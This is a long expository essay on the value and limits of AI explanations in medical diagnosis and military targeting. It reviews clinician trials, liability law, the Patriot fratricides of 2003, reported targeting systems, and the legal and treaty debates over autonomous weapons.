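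*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps didn't help them regain it.

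Biased AI with explanations led to a fall of 9.1 points, but the fall was larger without explanations. The heat maps therefore didn't cause the damage, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall as evidence that transparency can be counterproductive. The heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but this didn't prevent the fall. A clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, work out that the model was using age, and then discard a prediction that looked plausible.

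### Trials since 2023

Later studies have mostly found that AI predictions help clinicians more than the explanations that come with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus heat maps. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations showed them similar parts of images from the training data.

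| Clinicians | Without AI | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, ordinary model | about 73% correct | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| The same clinicians, biased models | about 73% correct | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% correct | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| 10 clinicians, age of a fetus | wrong by 23.5 days | wrong by 15.7 days | wrong by 14.3 days |

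In the last two rows, the gain from adding explanations was too small to rule out chance. Participants also varied widely around the averages. One of Nicolson's participants agreed with the model in 49% of cases before seeing explanations and in 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model's own estimates were off by only 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better to copy them, though they hadn't trained to estimate age by eye.

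Written reasons did better in a larger trial. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three saw output from GPT-4. Of these three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

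In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours throughout her body. The list of five diagnoses didn't include melanoma. The step-by-step answer correctly named a melanoma that had spread, on the grounds that the long blindness suggested an old disease of the eye.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't. One extra correct diagnosis can add up to 5 points to a group's average, so some of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses rather than from the explanations. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* also reports that a list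 of five possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to such lists.

A radiologist can use GPT-4's written steps by comparing each one with the scan, even if the steps don't reflect how it reached its answer, but other readers may lack the knowledge to do this. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on a study of skin diagnoses in which non-experts tended to trust wrong advice and clinicians were more likely to spot the mistakes. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, laypeople given a language model's explanations were about 13% more accurate when the AI was right and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice.

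Medical students seem to be closer to laypeople in this respect. In a trial with 111 novices, misleading explanations made diagnoses significantly worse, while correct ones did not significantly improve them (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Incorrect suggestions can also mislead qualified doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

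*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, 13 of which examined how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, so there is little evidence about doctors who use the same system every day and learn its weaknesses.

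### When persuasion pays

Persuasive reasons can lead people to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects in 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

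A citation therefore leads to 43 more corrections per 100 cases of the first kind and 57 fewer right answers per 100 of the second. It helps overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. This assumes the citation caused the whole difference, but questions with citations may have differed in other ways.

A model that is rarely wrong may do little harm even when doctors trust it too much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 correct diagnoses became wrong.

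When a doctor makes the same mistake as diagnostic software, investigators can't assume the doctor copied it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this by generating suggestions that some doctors never saw. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who didn't see it. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

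Radiologists can still copy many of a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a simulated system that gave 27 radiologists ten correct assessments of mammograms and then got 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A system can withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians scored 63% alone, 53% with the AI's predictions and 62% when the system withheld some of them. However, they also missed more conditions, so a hospital that adopts this approach has to make sure doctors don't treat a withheld prediction as an all-clear.

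### Whether medicine needs explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't give up accuracy for explanations. Like Babic and colleagues, who cite paracetamol, he points to drugs that doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked, such as aspirin and lithium. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. He thinks hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for the use they intend.

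Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of the explanations. A heat map may show that a network used a certain part of the lung, but not whether it responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant. Nicolson and colleagues quote their description of rigorous validation as a "more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability".

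The comparison with drugs supports London's argument only if hospitals test networks as thoroughly as drugs. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients and observe what happens to them. Most tests of networks compare predictions with existing records, and the model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice could have revealed the fault, but perhaps only after patients had died, whereas reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone.

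Validation and explanation reveal different faults. Testing a network at a new hospital reveals whether it relies on a marker specific to the original hospital, even if its heat maps look reasonable. A readable model reveals a rule that fits the records but is dangerous in use. London's argument is stronger if a network is much more accurate than any readable model, but he would need results from actual use, not just from old records.

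Other philosophers think doctors owe their patients more than accuracy. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who can't say why a network recommends a treatment can't give the patient what she needs to make an informed choice. Suppose a network recommends chemotherapy, and the patient would accept a slightly shorter life to avoid its side effects. She needs to know the expected benefits and harms, and whether the developers trained the network to maximise survival. Her doctor can tell her this from trial results and documents without explaining the network's weights. But if the network recommends something unusual for her, she can reasonably ask what sets her apart from other patients, and her doctor needs a faithful local explanation to answer.

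Clinicians also want explanations from AI systems. In a survey reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, although only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. This preference can't settle the dispute, because the experiments show that an explanation can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

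### Explanations in a safety case

Explanations may be more useful to the people who approve a system, because they have weeks to study it and can compare many patients. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) tried this with a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of pneumonia and other complications.

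Their partial safety case uses evidence from four sources:

- **Performance:** On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.923 and the best readable model 0.827. Jia and colleagues used this gap to justify choosing the less readable model.
- **Influential training examples:** They trained one network with and one without patients whose tube had to go back in within 48 hours. For one patient on whom the two disagreed, they estimated how each training example had affected the error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were such patients, so they left this group out.
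- **Attributions:** Averaged over all patients, the most important attributes included sedation, oxygen supply and ventilator settings, as doctors would expect. Ethnicity, gender and age had little influence.
- **Counterfactuals:** For one 78-year-old woman, they found three sets of changes that would turn "continue ventilation" into "ready". Each set changed at least five attributes, which they took as evidence that the prediction was robust for her.

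Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An attribute ranking can reassure doctors even when the model uses the right attribute in the wrong direction. In the pneumonia model, asthma would have looked like a sensible factor because doctors know that it affects the lungs. The counterfactuals are also weak, because there is no proof that a smaller change would fail. Changing four attributes, or even one, might have been enough.

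Leaving out the patients whose tube had to go back in also means that the network isn't trained on the people for whom a wrong "ready" is most dangerous. Nobody had used the network in patient care. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they showed robustness for only one patient, and that a real safety case would need much more evidence, often including clinical trials. They conclude that explanations can contribute to a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves. By comparison, the proof for the vancomycin controller covers every patient within its stated ranges.

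### Following or overriding the advice

When a patient is harmed, she can often sue the doctor, the hospital or the maker. A negligence claim against the doctor depends mainly on whether her treatment fell below the accepted standard of care. W. Nicholson Price and colleagues applied this to AI advice in American law in 2019. Suppose a system recommends a dose, and the patient suffers harm that the right dose would have prevented:

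| The system's advice | What the doctor gives | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, which is right | Unusual dose | Yes |
| Standard dose, which is wrong for this patient | Standard dose | No |
| Unusual dose, which is right | Standard dose | No |
| Unusual dose, which is wrong | Unusual dose | Yes |

A doctor is legally safest giving the standard dose, whatever the system recommends. This discourages her from following the system in the cases where it could improve on ordinary practice. Solaiman and Bloom, in *AI, Explainability, and Safeguarding Patient Safety in Europe*, cite Price's view that relying on AI is legally risky because few doctors do it yet. If most doctors come to rely on a system, the standard of care may change, and a doctor who ignores the system without a reason could be considered careless.

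A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installs a network without checking that it works on the hospital's scanners, or gives doctors too little time to question the network's outputs. The evidence for such a claim would be purchase records, local test results and staffing records.

Claims against the maker depend on product liability. Solaiman and Bloom write that the EU's 1985 directive required patients to prove a defect in a network whose hidden layers even experts couldn't explain. The new directive's presumptions ease that burden for newer products. Fear of liability may also affect the design. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expect that makers will program systems that search patient records so that they flag anything possibly relevant, and that doctors will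 have to read it all. A doctor who overlooks one important flag among hundreds could then take the blame for a design that protects the maker.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was careless. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked a large sample of American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after she received AI advice about a dose. Participants judged her more favourably if she had given standard care, and also if she had followed the advice. Accepting advice to give standard care therefore protected her, but rejecting advice to give an unusual dose gave no similar protection, because it meant providing standard care against the system's advice.

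Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too, although the image and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. They were more lenient towards the radiologist when told how often the system raised false alarms.

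That information matters because doctors are often right to override a system. If only 16% of a system's alarms are correct, as with the monitor described earlier, a radiologist who overrides one without further evidence will be right about five times in six. Jurors who hear only about the alarm that turned out to be correct can't know this. In a real trial they would also hear experts and discuss the case, so the experiments are better evidence of a bias than of how often doctors would lose in court.

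Hospitals could have radiologists record why they disagree with the software, so that a court could assess their reasons. But if radiologists must write an explanation only when they override an alarm, agreeing with the software becomes the easier choice.

### Outside the stated use

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use its maker states on the label and in the instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The instructions must name the medical conditions, patient groups and users the device is intended for. For software, they must also state the minimum requirements for the equipment it runs on.

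Suppose the maker of a pneumonia network states that it is for adults, for X-rays from two types of fixed scanner, and for use as a second opinion after a radiologist has read the image. A hospital could go outside these limits by using the network on children, on images from a portable scanner, or in an emergency department at night when no radiologist is present. In the last case the patients and images may be the same as in the maker's tests, but there is no radiologist to catch the errors, as the maker assumed there would be. For bone images, *Who Is the Surgeon Now* lists children's growth plates, severe deformity and metal from earlier operations among the cases where clinicians need to know not to trust an output.

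Using a network outside its stated use isn't automatically negligent. Doctors often prescribe drugs to children that regulators have approved only for adults, because they have other evidence that the drugs work. A hospital that does the same with a network needs its own evidence, such as results from several hundred children's X-rays that its radiologists have checked. Without such evidence, a patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital chose to rely on the network where nobody had tested it.

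The hospital may also become responsible for the network as its manufacturer, because the EU regulation can place that responsibility on a person or organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market. A doctor's decision to use the network on one child probably doesn't count as such a change, but a hospital policy of using it on all children might. The original maker may still be liable, since courts consider how it could have expected people to use the product. If its salespeople recommended the network to children's hospitals, a statement in the manual that it is intended for adults would be a weak defence.

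The maker can enforce some limits in the software. Image files usually record the patient's age and the type of scanner, so the program can reject a child's X-ray or one from an unknown machine. It can't easily detect whether a radiologist has looked at the image first. A hospital can also go outside the limits unintentionally, for example when it replaces a scanner and the technicians don't know that the network depends on the old one.

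## Errors in defence

In war, the enemy deliberately pushes a network's inputs outside the range in which it was tested, which a hospital may do by accident when it replaces a scanner. Soldiers who suspect that a network is being used to detect them change how they look and move until it misses them. Evidence about errors is also much scarcer than in transport or medicine, because armies keep most of it secret and the people harmed can seldom sue.

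### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Suppose a network that labels vehicles in drone images misses 1 tank in 100 in its tests, and every tank it misses has branches over its turret. An enemy that discovers this can put branches on all its tanks, and the network will miss nearly all of them. The test result was accurate for the mix of tanks in the test images, but the enemy has since changed that mix.

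In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot's detection system, which engineers had spent six days training on US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. Retraining the system on pictures of cardboard boxes would help against that trick but not against new ones. The account is one official's anecdote, not a published experiment.

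Runtime monitors are less effective against an opponent trying to deceive the network than against a drifting sensor, because the opponent can search for inputs that look normal. Verifying the network's behaviour over a range of input changes also helps little, because for images that range is too narrow to include a change as large as adding a cardboard box to the scene.

Armies may not find out that an enemy has adapted. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

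### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The best-documented errors come from the US Patriot air-defence system, which was automated but wasn't a neural network. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found several causes:

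- The criteria for such missiles were based on types found worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent.
- The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working.
- The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, and the crew had about a minute to decide.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the software.

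On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, while the Patriots had faced nine missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate could be deadly. At a rate of about one loss per 20,000 flights, the Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft while facing those nine attacks.

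Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and explain why a Tornado met them. With a neural network, they would have had to rerun it on the recorded radar track and on variations of that track. But a working identification device, a link to headquarters or more time might have saved the Tornado, whatever kind of software had misclassified it.

### Reported uses of AI in choosing targets

Armed forces have disclosed some uses of AI in targeting. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said that people checked the software's suggestions, but gave no error rate. Israel's army has described a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to its analysts.

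The evidence about Lavender, another Israeli system, is mostly anonymous testimony. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some reported spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was male. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The public can't check the list or the sample behind the 10%.

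A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone.

In 2026, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, mentions the strike but gives no evidence that AI played a part, so it shouldn't be counted as an AI error yet. The report is mainly about unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select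 or strike targets autonomously, which may not conflict with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice.

### Why victims can seldom sue

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so people harmed by a military network's error can't rely on the Act's duty to keep logs. If the maker also sells the network for civilian use, the Act can apply to that use.

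In Britain, combat immunity prevents courts from holding the armed forces negligent for what they do in battle. The Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). Some of the claims arose after one British tank fired on another in Iraq. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training, and the court allowed those claims to continue. By the same reasoning, a claim that officials tested a neural network carelessly in peacetime might survive, but a claim about an officer's decision to rely on it under fire probably wouldn't.

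American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and service members generally can't sue it for injuries connected with their service. This protection can extend to manufacturers. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air-defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

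Manufacturers can also use the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

A neural network fits the first condition poorly, because nobody writes down the rule it learns. If the government approved only a requirement to detect 95% of tanks, a claimant could argue that it never approved a rule that classifies tractors as tanks. The maker could answer that the government approved the training data and the test results. The third condition has a worse effect, because it gives the maker a legal reason not to look very hard for weaknesses. The maker need not warn of a weakness it hasn't discovered.

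### The responsibility of the state

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy if the state's soldiers launched the weapon, whether or not they understood the network.

Proving a breach is harder. The laws of war forbid attacks directed at civilians and require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a breach. If it isn't, an unexplained output proves little by itself. The claimant would then have to show that the state tested the network too little or gave its officers no real chance to check the network's labels, and the state holds the records needed to show either.

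Usually only another state can bring such a claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

### What a commander must have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for some crimes by their forces. The prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) words the test of knowledge differently, referring to a superior who had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach.

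A network isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If an operator fires in good faith at a tractor that the network labelled a tank, the commander can't be held responsible for a subordinate's crime, even if the commander was careless, because no subordinate committed one. The commander may still have broken national military law, which can punish neglect of duty.

Article 28 becomes relevant if operators use the network's labels as a pretext to attack targets they know are civilian, and their commander lets these crimes continue. The prosecutor has to prove what the commander knew about the operators, not why the network produced the labels. If the commander had received reports that 30 of the last 200 targets labelled as tanks were tractors, and that operators had recognised some of them before firing, she could hardly plead that the network was too complex to understand.

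Armies use different words to describe the care they expect. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard of human judgment with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum error rate.

### Criminal intent

Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them. An operator who mistakes civilians for a military target because of a neural network's false label lacks that intent. Even a perfect explanation of why the network produced that label would rarely change this, because the prosecutor has to prove what the operator thought.

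Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator knows the network's error rate. Suppose 5% of the vehicles that a network labels as tanks are civilian, and an operator who knows this approves 100 attacks without further checks. The probability that she hits at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, though each attack is 95% likely to hit a tank. When the accused didn't aim for a consequence, judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted its statute as requiring her to have been virtually certain that it would occur. The operator was virtually certain that the series would hit a civilian vehicle, but not that any particular attack would.

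The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough in *Galić*, a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Under that standard, a prosecutor could rely on evidence that the operator knew the error rate and failed to use an available check. An error that nobody could have expected would support neither charge.

### Legal review before use

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful in itself. Reviewers therefore need to know how often a weapon's neural network makes errors, under what conditions, and whether an enemy can cause them.

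An unexplained output matters more in an approval review than in a court trial. If the network labels one bus as a tank in testing and nobody knows why, the reviewer can't tell whether the error was a rare accident or a weakness that an enemy could exploit repeatedly. She can ask for tests on thousands of similar images, or by a team that tries to fool the network, and refuse approval if the results remain poor.

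Legal reviewers may not have time to commission new tests of a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memo of September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. That may be only enough time to read a good test report. Outsiders can't easily judge the reviews. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

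### The American rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving this phrase ambiguous.

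The directive calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can explain. This doesn't clearly demand a reason for each output, and an engineer who can describe the training data, the design and the known errors might satisfy it. Some weapons need approval from three senior officials:

| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
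| An operator selects each target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| It selects objects such as incoming missiles, under supervision, to defend bases, ships or vehicles | Not required |
| It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Not required |
| Any other weapon that selects its own targets | Required before formal development and again before fielding |

Patriot batteries that defend a base against missiles would probably fall in the second row. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review when there is an urgent military need.

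NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text doesn't require that, since it allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. This is fair to operators only if they have the time and information to disagree with the network's output.

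The rules are under revision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. No revised edition appears to be public, although one may exist. The memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't mention explainability. A provision in the annual defence bill would put human authority over lethal force into law, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

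### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. On 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

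About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief* adds that some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the text uses the phrase "elaboration" of an instrument. Existing law still applies, but no treaty deals specifically with these weapons.

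### Limits on target, area and duration

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest, including by type of target, area and duration. Take an armed drone that searches for rocket launchers where one civilian lorry passes per square kilometre per hour. If its network mistakes 0.5% of lorries for launchers, independently of one another, the limits make a large difference:

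| Area and duration | Lorries seen | Chance of at least one wrong attack | The same if the error rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 20 | 9.5% | 98.8% |
| 2 km² for 30 minutes | 1 | 0.5% | 20% |

As the last column shows, limits on area and duration reduce the number of lorries that the network sees but don't bound its error on any of them. If the enemy disguises its launchers as lorries and engineers retrain the network to find the launchers, the network's error rate for real lorries may rise sharply despite these limits. The limits are therefore weaker than a verified range. But no verified range yet covers every image of a lorry, whereas a clock and a satellite receiver can enforce these limits unless the enemy jams the receiver.

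A limit on target type is weaker still if the network has to enforce it. An order to attack only launchers doesn't help when the network mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Restricting the weapon to places without civilians works better, because it makes such mistakes less harmful, but somebody has to know that the civilians have left.

### A ban or the existing law

Supporters of a ban argue that machines shouldn't decide who dies, however accurate they are. Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible also supports a ban. Another argument is that an army can't honestly promise that a network will distinguish soldiers from civilians if the enemy can change the inputs after the tests. A ban would also spare courts from deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

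The United States maintains that existing humanitarian law can govern these weapons. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Some automated defences save lives because people are too slow to stop an incoming missile, and if a network mistook fewer civilians for fighters than frightened soldiers do, that would be a reason to use it. Governments also doubt that rivals would obey a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* mentions that competitors may develop such weapons. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for an operator's approval.

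Existing law states an attacker's duties fairly well, but breaches are hard to prove because claims against a state, a commander or an operator depend on test reports, logs and error rates that the state can classify. A ban on autonomous weapons would make some of that evidence unnecessary, because using the weapon would itself be the breach. But someone would still have to prove that no person had selected the target, and that evidence would be in the same logs. Either approach would therefore need a duty to keep the logs and show them to an investigator the army doesn't control.
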